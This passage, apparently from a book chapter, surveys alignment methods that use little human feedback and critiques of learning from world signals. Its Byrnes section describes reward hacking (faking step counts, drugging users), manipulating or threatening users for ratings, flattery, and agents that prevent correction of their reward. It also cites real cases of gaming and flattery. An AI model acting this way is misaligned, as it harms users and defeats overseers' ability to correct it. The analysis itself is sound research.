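| eva | ArmoRM | Preference data used to train ArmoRM, and the starting prompts |
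| Language Self-Play | Skywork-Reward-V2 and a checklist | Preference data used to train the reward model, and the designers' criteria |

Once the developers have these components, they can run all three rounds of competition without consulting anyone. If people began to prefer much shorter answers after PairRM was trained, SPPO would still produce the same model, because neither the 60,000 prompts nor the competition would reflect the change.

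The contest can still make a model better at satisfying people. PairRM can give a high score to a good answer that the Mistral model seldom produces, and SPPO makes such answers more common. DPO and SPPO produced quite different results with the same 0.4-billion-parameter judge, so a better training method can help even when the judge stays the same. But the contest can't correct any errors in PairRM's predictions of what people want. Someone would have to collect new comparisons to do that.

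## Language models that judge their own answers

SPPO's judge, PairRM, learned from human comparisons. Developers can instead use the language model itself to judge which answer is better, so training uses almost no new human labels. People then influence the result mainly through the instructions they write, a small set of examples, and the pretraining text.

### Constitutional AI step by step

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, described how the AI company Anthropic trained an assistant to avoid harmful answers without human labels identifying the harmful ones. The researchers wrote a short list of principles in ordinary language, which they called a constitution, and had models apply it. They started with an assistant that had learned from human comparisons to be helpful, whether or not the request was harmful. The method has four steps:

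1. Critique: the assistant answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful response. An instruction, based on a randomly chosen principle, then asks it to point out what is wrong with its answer.
2. Revision: the assistant rewrites the answer to fix the problem. It repeats the critique and revision four times, and a pretrained model then trains on all the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.
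3. AI comparison: the newly trained model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A feedback model reads both, along with a principle, and gives the probability that each is the better one.
4. Training: a preference model learns from these AI comparisons and from human comparisons about helpfulness. The assistant then practises against the preference model through reinforcement learning.

In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommends an app. The assistant then writes a critique of its answer, noting that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal, and revises the answer to advise against it. Bai and colleagues found that the first revision usually removed most of the harm. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models did almost as well without them, so an instruction to write a less harmful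 answer was apparently enough.

One principle used in the comparisons was to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The principle did not define those words, so the feedback model, usually a pretrained model with no further training, had to rely on what it had learned about such people from human writing.

Bai and colleagues got much better results when they recorded the feedback model's probabilities than when they recorded only which answer it preferred. Recording probabilities also avoids the distortion described earlier, in which self-labelling turns a 90% preference into a unanimous one. When the feedback model reasoned in writing first, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 100%, and assistants trained on them gave more extreme answers. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% helped.

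### How much people contributed

| Ingredient | From people | From models |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | 16 for revisions, 16 for comparisons | None |
| Harmful prompts for revisions and comparisons | 42,496 | 140,335 |
| Helpfulness prompts | 135,296 | None |
| Extra prompts for reinforcement learning | None | 965,442 |
| Comparisons about harm | None | 182,831 |
| Comparisons about helpfulness | 135,296 | None |

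The models replaced human labels only for judgments about harm, so people still supplied 43% of the comparisons and 14% of the prompts used in reinforcement learning. People also wrote sample critiques, revisions and comparisons for the models to follow.

Crowdworkers judged the finished assistant less harmful than one trained on human comparisons about both helpfulness and harm. The test was not quite fair to the human labels, because the workers who produced them had simply chosen the less harmful answer, often an evasive one, while those in the final test were told to prefer answers that explained their objections. Bai and colleagues could write this new standard into their principles, but updating the human labels would have meant collecting thousands of new ones.

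With too much training, the assistant became overly harsh or added stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to hostile prompts. Someone had to read the answers to notice this problem. The researchers then rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help.

### Written principles in 2026

Bai and colleagues chose their principles ad hoc and said that a wider group should develop later ones. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude, a long document that replaces the list of separate principles and explains the reasons behind them. The company thinks these explanations will help Claude apply the principles in unfamiliar situations. Claude uses the document to produce training data, including conversations, answers that fit its values, and rankings of possible answers. Anthropic asked outside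 experts and earlier Claude models for comments, but the company decides what goes into the document.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" because the company expects Claude, having learned from human text, to reason with human concepts by default. The method still depends on pretraining to give these words their meaning.

Other developers use rubrics made up of yes-or-no questions. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a study of training with rubrics in which 90.2% of the weight was on criteria that reward an answer for including something. Longer answers met more of these criteria, so training made answers longer, even though each criterion may have been reasonable on its own.

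### Self-rewarding language models

In Constitutional AI, the preference model stays fixed while the assistant trains. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used one model to both answer prompts and judge the answers, hoping its judgment would improve along with its answers.

They started with Llama 2 70B and trained it on 3,200 example answers written by people. They also gave it 1,630 examples of judging, in which a model had scored answers and its scores agreed with human rankings. Each round then had four steps:

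1. A separate chat model writes new prompts in the style of the human ones.
2. The current model writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scores each answer out of five, three times, and the scores are averaged. The instructions award points for qualities such as relevance, usefulness and clarity.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a pair, and DPO makes the higher-scoring one more likely.

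The win rates below are from AlpacaEval 2.0, without the correction for answer length.

| Training | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo | Average answer length (characters) | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human examples, including judging | 9.9% | 1,092 | 78.7% |
| One self-rewarding round | 15.4% | 1,552 | 80.4% |
| Two self-rewarding rounds | 20.4% | 2,552 | 81.7% |

The model became a better judge, mostly because of human data. Before training on the judging examples, it agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs. The 1,630 examples raised agreement by 13.6 points, and the two self-rewarding rounds added three more. The wording of the instructions also mattered, since the model without judging examples agreed with human rankings on only 26.6% of pairs when given a different five-point scale.

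Answers more than doubled in length, which may explain some of the higher win rates. Yuan and colleagues also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model wrote each one, and found that the later versions had a larger advantage over a model trained only on example answers. But over the two rounds, scores fell from 60.3 to 57.7 on a test of school mathematics and from 35.5 to 31.9 on a test of factual questions. The researchers think their training mainly helps the model make better use of what it already knows. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also reports that existing self-rewarding methods do poorly at mathematics.

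Yuan and colleagues stopped after these two rounds and expected the gains to level off eventually. A simplified version of the loop shows one way this can happen. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a model whose reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability it already gives that answer. Putting this reward into the choice rule for anchored policies gives

p_new ∝ p_old × exp(ln(p_old)/λ) = p_old^(1 + 1/λ)

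With λ = 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. If a model gives three answers 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, the next version gives them 78%, 20% and 2% of the time, and the version after that 94%, 6% and less than 0.1%. This is useful if the most common answer is correct, but if the answers suit different people, the model almost stops giving the one that suits the smallest group.

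Yuan and colleagues' model followed written instructions to score answers, so it could give a low score to an answer it often produced. But the same network produced both the answers and the scores, and no new human judgements were added between rounds to correct the scores.

A judge's preferences can also make answers shorter. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) trained a model to write more like people speak. The AI judge picked the shorter answer in 68% of the training pairs, and the trained model's answers became too short. Even when the two answers in each pair were almost equal in length, the model learned to write shorter ones, because colloquial language tends to be brief. The researchers caught this because they had set an acceptable range of lengths in advance. They fixed it by adding some training to imitate the example answers.

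### Do models favour their own answers?

Several studies have measured *self-preference bias*, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers more than their quality warrants. This bias is hard to measure because the judge's own answers may really be better.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) therefore had models compare answers of about equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 models' answers to 100 questions, and the researchers paired answers whose scores differed by no more than 0.25 out of 10. They measured how much more often a judge chose its own answer than its general preferences would predict. More capable models were not reliably fairer, and some that were good at recognising quality still strongly favoured their own answers. Having judges compare one quality at a time, such as accuracy or clarity, reduced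 the bias by 31.5% on average. "Equal quality" depends on the two scoring models' judgments, although their classifications agreed with human experts on 79.8% of deliberately difficult pairs.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used tasks whose answers a program can check, such as following an instruction to avoid commas or writing code that passes tests. They divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failed answers by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. For medical conversations, which a program can't check, they used the majority verdict of five AI judges as the reference.

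| Judge | Following instructions | Code | Medical conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |

GPT-5's ratio for code is less alarming than it looks, because 97% of its verdicts were correct and the ratio compares only the few mistakes. Its ratio for following instructions could easily be due to chance. A model may also overlook a bug in its own code for the same reason it wrote the bug, rather than because it favours its own work. A majority vote among judges from five model families reduced the bias on the instruction task but did not eliminate it.

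Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested whether question difficulty explains the results. A model that gets a question wrong may also be bad at judging answers to it, and so sometimes choose its own wrong answer by guessing. To test this, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how often the judge chose the replacement. On a reading test, Llama 3.1 8B chose its own wrong answers 33.5% of the time, but chose other models' wrong answers even more often. When they applied this check to four earlier studies, about half the results were no longer statistically significant.

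Some bias remained, especially in larger models. On a set of general requests, Qwen2.5 models' excess preference for their own inferior answers was about zero for the smallest versions, 4.9 percentage points at 7 billion parameters and 11.9 points at 32 billion. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that greater ability does not make a judge fair.

In a self-rewarding loop, the model writes all the answers it compares, so favouring its own answers over other models' makes no direct difference. The biases behind that preference can still matter. A model that often writes bullet points and favours them when judging will tend to give its highest scores to its answers with the most bullet points, and training will add more. The model will also tend to miss the errors it is most likely to make.

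### Labels that predict one another

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for training a model to judge answers without human labels or judging examples. The premise is that a pretrained model already has concepts such as truth and helpfulness, and training only has to bring them out. The method, Internal Coherence Maximization, searches for a set of labels that do not contradict each other and that the model can easily predict from one another.

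For instance, suppose the model has to label these four claims true or false:

- Lying is more harmless than honesty.
- Honesty is more harmless than lying.
- Cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
- Writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on software tests.

The first two claims cannot both be true, and the last two cannot both be true either. That still allows four ways of labelling them, including one in which lying and cheating are harmless. Given the pretrained model's understanding of "harmless", the most likely labelling is the one in which honesty and correct code are harmless.

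The method scores a set of labels as

U = α × Σ ln P(label | its example and all the other labelled examples) − contradictions

where α sets how much predictability counts. If the model gave each of four labels a 90% probability based on the other three, the sum would be 4 × ln 0.9, or about −0.42. If the labels followed no pattern it recognised and each had a probability of 50%, the sum would be about −2.77.

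Checking every possible set would take far too long, so the search proceeds in steps:

1. Give eight examples random labels.
2. Pick another example, or one that already has a label, and give it the label the model finds most likely in light of the rest.
3. Resolve any contradictions by choosing the consistent labels with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if it raises U. If it lowers U, keep it only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.

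Because the search can revisit earlier labels, even starting with eight wrong labels reduced accuracy only moderately. The rule against contradictions prevents a trivial solution in which every label is the same and therefore easy to predict. Without the rule, the search nearly always ended with the same label on every comparison of chatbot answers.

The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3 models trained on different labels. The reference labels for mathematics and truthfulness are the benchmarks' correct answers. For helpfulness and harmlessness, each human training label is one person's choice, while the test uses the majority choice of four people.

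| Task | Reference or human labels | Labels from GPT-4o | The model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematics solutions | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Identifying true answers | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |

On the last task, the method beat training on human labels, even though people's choices also define the correct answers in the test. The training labels contained individual mistakes and tastes, while the test averaged some of these out, which favors a method that finds what most people would say. This advantage would be smaller if the aim were to learn what a particular person prefers.

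An earlier method that relied on logical consistency alone reached only 53% on this task, close to guessing. Avoiding contradictions is not enough, and the newer method depends mostly on the model's sense of which labels belong together. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains this theoretically by treating the pretrained model as a starting belief about which labels are likely. The paper notes that the coherence search is unsupervised but the full training process is not.

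Wen and colleagues then tried the method on Claude 4 Sonnet. They had the pretrained model label 5,000 pairs of answers for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, trained a reward model on the labels, and used it to train an assistant. For comparison, they trained a second assistant with a reward model based on high-quality human labels. Anthropic's reward model for Claude 4 Opus scored the two assistants about equally on average. The assistant trained without human labels did better at chat and safety but worse at mathematics and code.

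The reward models differed more. The Claude 4 Sonnet reward model trained on 5,000 human labels was more accurate on average than the one trained on Sonnet's own labels. It was right 66% of the time on two difficult sets of comparisons, while most of the others were close to chance. With only 512 human labels, the reward model did worse than one trained on 5,000 of Sonnet's own. Self-generated labels can therefore save a lot of human work, but a few thousand careful human judgements still made this reward model more accurate than Sonnet's own labels did.

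### The poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues also designed a task that they expected to be impossible. They imagined a person who likes poems about the sun, and made pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun". That poem always counted as better. The model was asked which poem was better, but wasn't told about this preference. The method did no better than random guessing.

The method can recover judgements that the model has already learned from human text, but it cannot discover the taste of an individual whose preferences it has no information about. For example, preferring poems about the sun is consistent, but so is preferring poems about the moon or poems without adjectives. Nothing in the unlabelled poems or in the model's general idea of a good poem favours the sun over these alternatives, so more searching would not help.

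A few labels might be enough, because ten well-chosen comparisons could single out one simple rule among about 1,000, just as ten yes-or-no answers could single out one of the 1,024 sets of driving conventions. The person could also say that they like poems about the sun, which is much the same as writing a principle. Wen and colleagues suggest combining their method with a constitution, but say people would still need to check whether the model interprets it as they intended.

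### Simulated societies and negotiations

*Training Socially Aligned Language Models on Simulated Human Society* (2023), by Ruibo Liu and colleagues, introduced Stable Alignment, a method meant to replace human feedback with simulated social experience. The setup resembles the simulated society that Gabriel considered. Language-model agents occupy positions on a grid. One agent answers a question, its neighbours comment on the answer and rate it, and the first agent revises it. Another language model, acting as an observer, scores the results. A smaller model then trains on the drafts, comments, ratings and revisions. The released dataset contains about 169,000 such samples. Liu and colleagues report better results than existing methods on alignment benchmarks and in human evaluations.

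In this society, the neighbours' opinions are language models' predictions of what someone might say. The researchers chose the questions and told the observer what to score, and the observer decided which answers were good.

*Self-Alignment of Large Language Models via Monopolylogue-based Social Scene Simulation* (Xianghe Pang and colleagues, 2024) introduces MATRIX, in which one model plays everybody an answer might affect. If a user asks how to get a noisy neighbour evicted, the model might play the user, the neighbour and the landlord. It then revises its answer based on what happened in the simulated scene. The developers train the model on the revised answers, so it does not need to run a simulation for every user. In 875 ratings by people, a trained model with 13 billion parameters did better than GPT-4.

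Simulating the neighbour may reveal a harm the model would otherwise miss. But the model also determines who is affected, how they react and whether the result is harmful, so anyone it leaves out has no influence on the answer. The human ratings can show that people like the finished answers, but not that the simulated neighbour's wishes match those of a real one.

Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by having it negotiate with a frozen copy of itself in *Learning to Negotiate* (March 2026). Gemini 3 Pro generated 1,100 dilemmas and 25 pairs of opposing roles. In one test case, a client tells a therapist about a crime for which someone else is in prison. One copy argues for confidentiality and the other for justice.

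The copies have up to seven turns each to agree on a plan. GPT-4o-mini decides whether they have agreed, then scores the final answer from 0 to 5. If they fail to agree, the reward is zero. The score measures "Collective Agency", a combination of knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality that some of the same researchers had earlier proposed as a goal. The researchers chose this goal, and no one in the experiment voted for it or negotiated over it.

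During training, the rate of agreement rose from about 91% to 97%. GPT-5.2 then compared the trained model's solutions with those of the original model and of a model trained towards the same goal without negotiation.

| Comparison | Better at resolving the conflict | Closer to Collective Agency on open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation against original | 63.0% | 63.4% |
| No negotiation against original | 41.8% | 68.7% |
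| Negotiation against no negotiation | 72.8% | 40.4% |

The figures are the first model's win rates, excluding cases where the verdict changed with the order of the answers. Training towards Collective Agency alone made the model worse at resolving conflicts, and adding negotiation more than made up for this. Practising negotiation seems to have taught the model a useful skill, although Anantaprayoon and colleagues did not test whether the gain came from the negotiation or from the dilemmas and opposing roles. They also did not use human evaluators, and they note that a quick agreement may be a premature compromise. A reward of zero for disagreement would discourage the model from holding out even when the other side's proposal was unfair.

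### Does the model already know human values?

The optimistic interpretation is that a pretrained model already knows human values and only needs prompting to apply them. People often explain their reasons in writing, so a model can learn more from text than from behaviour alone. The best evidence for this interpretation comes from Wen and colleagues, whose method started with random labels and still recovered a concept of helpfulness that matched majority opinion better than the one learned from individual people's labels. Constitutional AI also worked, even though its principles would have been too vague for a system that had not learned from human writing.

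A more sceptical reading is that these methods amplify whatever the text and the judge contain. This would explain the longer answers, the stock reassurances and the failure on the poems. It would also explain some of the successes, because when the common judgement is the one people want, a model that amplifies it looks the same as one that knows human values.

The two readings differ most where people disagree, and here the evidence favours the sceptical one. Pretraining text contains many conflicting values, and some groups have written much more of it than others. A model might describe all of these values accurately, but a single reward model has to give each answer one score. Asking the model which answer is better does not settle whose values should determine that score. In these experiments, the researchers made that choice when they wrote the principles, chose the goal or decided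 that the majority of four people was correct.

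## Whether signals from the world can stand in for human judgement

A language model that judges its own answers relies mostly on what people have already written. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo and AlphaZero research, and Richard Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, propose that systems learn instead from the results of their actions in the world. A fitness assistant could learn from whether its user's heart rate improved, and a language tutor could learn from its student's exam results.

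### Judging advice by its results

In most current training, a person reads an answer and decides whether it is good before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), call this prejudgement. For example, a rater might choose between two cake recipes without baking either. They argue that prejudgement limits what a system can learn, because a rater who does not see the value of an unusual strategy will score it badly even if it would have worked well.

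"Welcome to the Era of Experience" argues for *grounded rewards*, which are signals from the environment. A system searching for stronger materials could learn from measurements of tensile strength, and one working on global warming from carbon dioxide levels. People can also supply grounded rewards by reporting whether a cake was tasty or a headache went away, as long as they report on the result and not the plan.

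Waiting for the results of advice corrects a weakness in human ratings. The thumbs-up clicks that OpenAI used for GPT-4o recorded users' first reactions, whereas a month later a user could report that the advice had turned out badly. Even then, the user may not know what would have happened with different advice.

Signals from the world can take a long time to arrive. If a fitness assistant had to wait a week for the result of each exercise plan, it would need about 94,000 years with one user to get as many results as AlphaGo Zero got in three days. With a million users it would need about five weeks, but a plan that works for one person may not work for another. Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent could also learn a model of the world and use it to predict, for instance, how recommending a gym would affect a user's sleep. Planning with such a model is faster than waiting for results,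 but the agent then depends on the model's accuracy.

Measurements also differ in how much of the goal they capture. Tensile strength covers most of what an engineer means by a strong material. A low resting heart rate is only one sign of fitness, and beta blockers, which are common heart medicines, can lower it without making anyone fitter.

### Rewards on two levels

A single measurement cannot express everything a user might want, so Silver and Sutton propose that a neural network choose and combine signals to suit the user's goal. The network might base the reward on heart rate, sleep and steps for a user who wants to get fitter, or on exam results for one who wants help with Spanish. Users would also occasionally report how satisfied they are, and this feedback would adjust the network.

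The chapter describes the idea in words. In its simplest form, the reward is a weighted sum of n signals, x₁ to xₙ, and the problem has two levels:

- Lower level: find the policy π_w that maximises the average of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ
- Upper level: choose the weights w that maximise F(π_w)

F is the user's satisfaction with what the policy does. The lower level can use every reading from the user's devices, while the upper level needs only occasional feedback. A user who gives one rating a week supplies 52 ratings a year, while a tracker that records heart rate every minute supplies more than half a million readings in the same period. Silver and Sutton conclude that "a small amount of human data may facilitate a large amount of autonomous learning".

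Suppose a fitness assistant is choosing between two plans. The table gives invented figures for each plan's effects compared with the user's current routine, and for its reward under two sets of weights.

| | Hard training | Moderate exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in resting heart rate (beats per minute) | 6 | 4 |
| Extra sleep per night (hours) | −1 | 0.5 |
| Extra steps per day (thousands) | 8 | 4 |
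| Reward with weights of 1, 1 and 1 | 13 | 8.5 |
| Reward with weights of 1, 4 and 0.25 | 4 | 7 |

With equal weights, the assistant recommends hard training. The user sleeps badly and reports being exhausted. In response, the upper level raises the weight on sleep to 4 and cuts the weight on steps to 0.25, and the assistant then recommends moderate exercise. A few complaints change all later advice without the user having to compare two exercise plans.

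Silver and Sutton cite AlphaProof as their precedent for learning so much from so little human data. By their count, it began with about 100,000 proofs by mathematicians and then generated 100 million more. Lean checked each of the generated proofs, but the fitness assistant's reward is an estimate of what one user wants, and the user may have to keep correcting it.

### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

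Silver and Sutton now run separate companies that aim to build systems of this general kind. Silver left Google DeepMind and became a director of Ineffable Intelligence, a London start-up, in January 2026. In April, the company raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*, calls this Europe's largest seed investment, meaning a company's first substantial round of funding. The British state also invested, according to the UK government's *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge*. When the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power in June, it had no product, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*.

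*Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin's announcement of an investment by the venture capital firm Sequoia, describes a planned "superlearner" that would discover everything through its own experience, from basic movement to new science, without pretraining or imitating people. This goes further than Silver and Sutton's chapter, in which agents learn *predominantly* from experience and a network interprets a user's request. A system that had never seen human text would first have to learn what a request such as "improve my fitness" meant.

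Sutton founded Oak Lab in Toronto with his former student Khurram Javed (The Decoder, *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*). In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they say they want to build an agent with a trillion parameters that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain. They consider synthetic training data "a big mistake" because of what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's approximations always need updating. The same reasoning would apply to an agent's estimate of what its user wants.

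Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) outlines Sutton's design, in which every component keeps learning and the agent continually forms new abstractions. These features are about how the agent learns, and would work with many different rewards.

Neither Huang and Lin nor the UK government's announcement discusses safety or explains what Ineffable's system will be rewarded for. In their chapter, Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents which act alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and that systems which do not think in human terms may be harder to interpret. But they also expect some safety benefits, though no guarantee of perfect alignment. An agent that learns from experience could notice that it was upsetting people and change its behaviour, and its users could gradually correct a bad reward. The time that real experiments take might also slow an AI system's efforts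 to improve itself.

### Gaming the signals

Steven Byrnes, who researches how to give reinforcement learning agents the motives their designers intend, agrees that such agents are likely to become very powerful. But in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he argues that the plan for steering them would fail.

He first objects that an agent can raise each signal in ways the user would hate. If the reward counts steps recorded by a wearable tracker, the agent could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. It could increase sleep by drugging the user, or improve all the fitness signals by forcing the user to exercise. An agent with five years to improve someone's Spanish exam results could steal money for tutors or bribe the examiner.

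In the fitness example, suppose the shaker records 30,000 extra steps a day. With the corrected weights, this earns 0.25 × 30 = 7.5, slightly more than the 7 for moderate exercise. If the user complains and the weight on steps falls to zero, moderate exercise earns 6, but drugging the user to sleep five hours longer earns 4 × 5 = 20.

These cases are thought experiments, and they assume an agent that can do much more than send advice to a phone. Milder versions have already occurred in simple systems, such as the boat that circled for points and the robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball. Designers usually respond by switching the system off, changing the reward and training it again. Byrnes expects this to keep working for some time, but he worries about agents that plan well enough to foresee the correction and prevent it.

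His second objection is that the user's feedback is also a signal that an agent could manipulate. An agent rewarded for satisfied users could threaten them into giving good ratings, or exploit a flaw in how the system records ratings. If the reward came from signs of happiness and distress, the agent could benefit from altering the people who showed those signs. A less capable agent might flatter its users.

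The third objection concerns the upper level. Byrnes imagines a system that chooses among all the possible weightings of 100 signals, a set of possible rewards he calls "a 100-dimensional snake pit". If every weighting would lead a capable agent to do something dangerous, choosing cleverly among them does not help.

A short calculation supports him, at least for weighted sums. If 100 signals have positive weights that add up to one, at least one weight must be 0.01 or more. An agent that can fake that signal without changing the others beats an honest plan if the fake reading exceeds 100 times the honest plan's reward. Even if designers capped every signal, an agent that faked all of them up to their caps would earn at least as much reward as any honest agent.

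Silver and Sutton's network could combine signals in ways other than adding them. For example, it could count steps only when the user's heart rate rises at the same time, so putting the step counter in a paint shaker would produce no reward. Byrnes expects a capable agent to keep finding new loopholes. Whether the approach works also depends on how much the agent can fake. If the agent can only send messages, some ways of weighting the signals may produce good behaviour, and the user's feedback can help to find them. There are likely to be fewer such weightings the more the agent can do in the world.

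One possible defence is to reward only short-term results, such as fitness over the next hour, so that taking control of the user's life would take too long to increase the reward. But Silver and Sutton want agents that pursue goals over months or years. Byrnes points out that some of Silver's colleagues at DeepMind have studied a method called MONA, which avoids rewarding long-term strategies that people do not understand. Those researchers treat such strategies as a danger, while Silver and Sutton see them as an advantage of learning from experience.

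### Knowing what someone wants without caring about it

Byrnes's fourth objection is that observing people teaches an agent what they want, but does not make the agent want it for them. In his example, someone who watches Ahmed queue for ice cream learns that Ahmed wants ice cream and that queuing is a way to get it. This gives the observer a reason to join the queue only if they already like ice cream. Similarly, a hunter may understand an animal's desires very well and use that understanding to kill it.

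Most people tend to adopt the behaviour of those they like, and they feel bad when others suffer. Byrnes attributes this to innate social drives, which he treats as part of the brain's reward function. An agent whose reward came from step counts and exam results would have no such drives unless somebody designed them. He therefore expects it to cooperate only as long as that earned more reward.

Elsewhere, Byrnes illustrates the point by imagining a version of AlphaZero that trains without self-play, only against many Go players hired online, from beginners to experts. These players would greatly affect the program, since all its experience would involve them. But it would learn to exploit their mistakes, and it would have no reason to imitate them or do what they wanted.

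The players would struggle to teach the program anything else. If they wanted it to play cautiously, they could wait for a cautious move and then lose on purpose, but this would fail whenever the program was already certain to win, because the result would be the same anyway. They would also find it hard to lose by the right amount when a move was only partly cautious, or to reward a style that takes a whole game to show. By contrast, a person comparing two clips of behaviour can pick the more cautious one.

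Go is a zero-sum game, so the program gains nothing by helping its opponent. In a cooperative game such as *Overcooked*, where agents make soup together, an agent has a reason to fit in with its partner, but only as far as this earns more reward. Byrnes makes a similar point about craft brewers, who keep their yeast alive and well fed because this makes good beer.

### Distress signals and other replies

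Before Byrnes published his criticism, Silver had discussed the problem on DeepMind's podcast, using the well-known thought experiment of an AI system that is told to make paperclips and covers the world with them. He said that if the system's overall goal were to support human well-being, it would detect people's distress as soon as it started making too many paperclips and would switch to a different combination of signals. He added that he did not claim to have the answers and that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research.

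This reply works if the harm causes distress early enough, the distress signals stay reliable, and the agent lets them change its reward. The first condition sometimes fails even when the agent isn't clever, since people often liked the flattering answers GPT-4o gave them. Whether the other two conditions hold depends partly on which level of the problem the agent is trying to solve.

Suppose the fitness assistant tries to maximise the current, equally weighted reward. Hard training scores 13 on this measure. If the user complains and the weights change, the assistant will switch to moderate exercise, which scores only 8.5 on the same measure. An assistant that could foresee this would gain 4.5 by preventing the complaint. If it instead tried to maximise the user's satisfaction directly, as Silver and Sutton suggest in a footnote, it would benefit from a change of weights that improved its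 ratings, but it would also benefit from pressuring or deceiving the user into giving good ratings.

Today's training methods do not usually produce agents that plan around changes to their own reward. Byrnes's argument applies to agents that model their users and plan far ahead, the kind Silver and Sutton hope to build.

Sutton replied to Byrnes on X in April 2025, and Byrnes answered, but Sutton's scepticism about the danger is clearer in a talk that Byrnes quotes. Sutton asked whether the threat is a property of AI systems or something people project onto them, and observed that "they don't even exist yet". Byrnes replies that Sutton's own chapter predicts how future systems will behave by reasoning about their algorithms, and that people can reason about their motives in the same way. This seems right as far as it goes. If the design is specific enough to predict that agents will adapt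 to human distress, others can reasonably ask what else those agents might do about it.

Byrnes has no complete solution either, though he thinks one probably exists. *Perils of Under- vs Over-Sculpting AGI Desires* (August 2025) describes a dilemma. If training keeps adjusting an agent's motives to fit the reward, the agent may come to exploit the reward's errors. If designers stop the adjustment early, the agent may keep motives that fit the reward only in situations it has already met. *We Need a Field of Reward Function Design* (December 2025) calls for more research on the reward itself. *Why We Should Expect Ruthless Sociopath ASI* (February 2026) restates his pessimism about artificial superintelligence.

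Some rewards depend only on an agent's outward behaviour and its effects, while others also depend on what the agent is thinking. An assistant that loses reward only when someone catches it lying gets the same reward for telling the truth as for lying undetected. People, however, can feel guilty about a lie that nobody has discovered. Byrnes believes the human reward function draws on a person's thoughts in this way, but says that nobody knows how it works. Designers might try to imitate it by examining an agent's internal plans and basing rewards on the results, but training might then also favour plans that the examination could not detect.

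### One behaviour, several possible goals

Silver and Sutton rely on users to correct the reward. If an agent could work out what people want just by watching them, it might not need this feedback. The result mentioned earlier, from Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann's *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018), explains why watching is not enough.

We can divide an explanation of someone's behaviour into a reward R, which is what the person wants, and a *planner* p, which is how the person turns wants into actions. An explanation fits if p(R) = π, where π is the observed behaviour. People are not perfectly rational, so an observer has to infer both R and p from π alone.

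Suppose a woman chooses tea over coffee every morning. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Value of tea | Value of coffee | How she chooses | A helpful assistant would bring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, with reward R | 1 | 0 | Takes the best option | Tea |
| Perfectly irrational, with reward −R | −1 | 0 | Takes the worst option | Coffee |
| Indifferent, with no reward | 0 | 0 | Follows a fixed habit | Either |

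All three explanations predict tea tomorrow, so watching her for a thousand more mornings would not help the observer choose between them. They also predict the same behaviour in any new situation if the observer extends them in the same way. Yet an assistant that acted on the second explanation would bring her the drink she least wanted.

The second explanation seems absurd, and a natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can express it. If the shortest program that reproduces all of a person's behaviour takes a million bits, turning it into any of the three explanations might take another hundred. For the first, the program defines R as 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else. For the second, it then changes one sign in the reward and another in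 the planner. For the third, it uses the behaviour itself as the habit.

An explanation's planner and reward must together reproduce the behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than a million bits. All three are therefore close to the shortest possible, and simplicity gives little basis for choosing among them. The true explanation may even be longer, because it would have to specify which of someone's late nights reflect a love of parties and which reflect weak self-control, and the behaviour alone does not contain that information.

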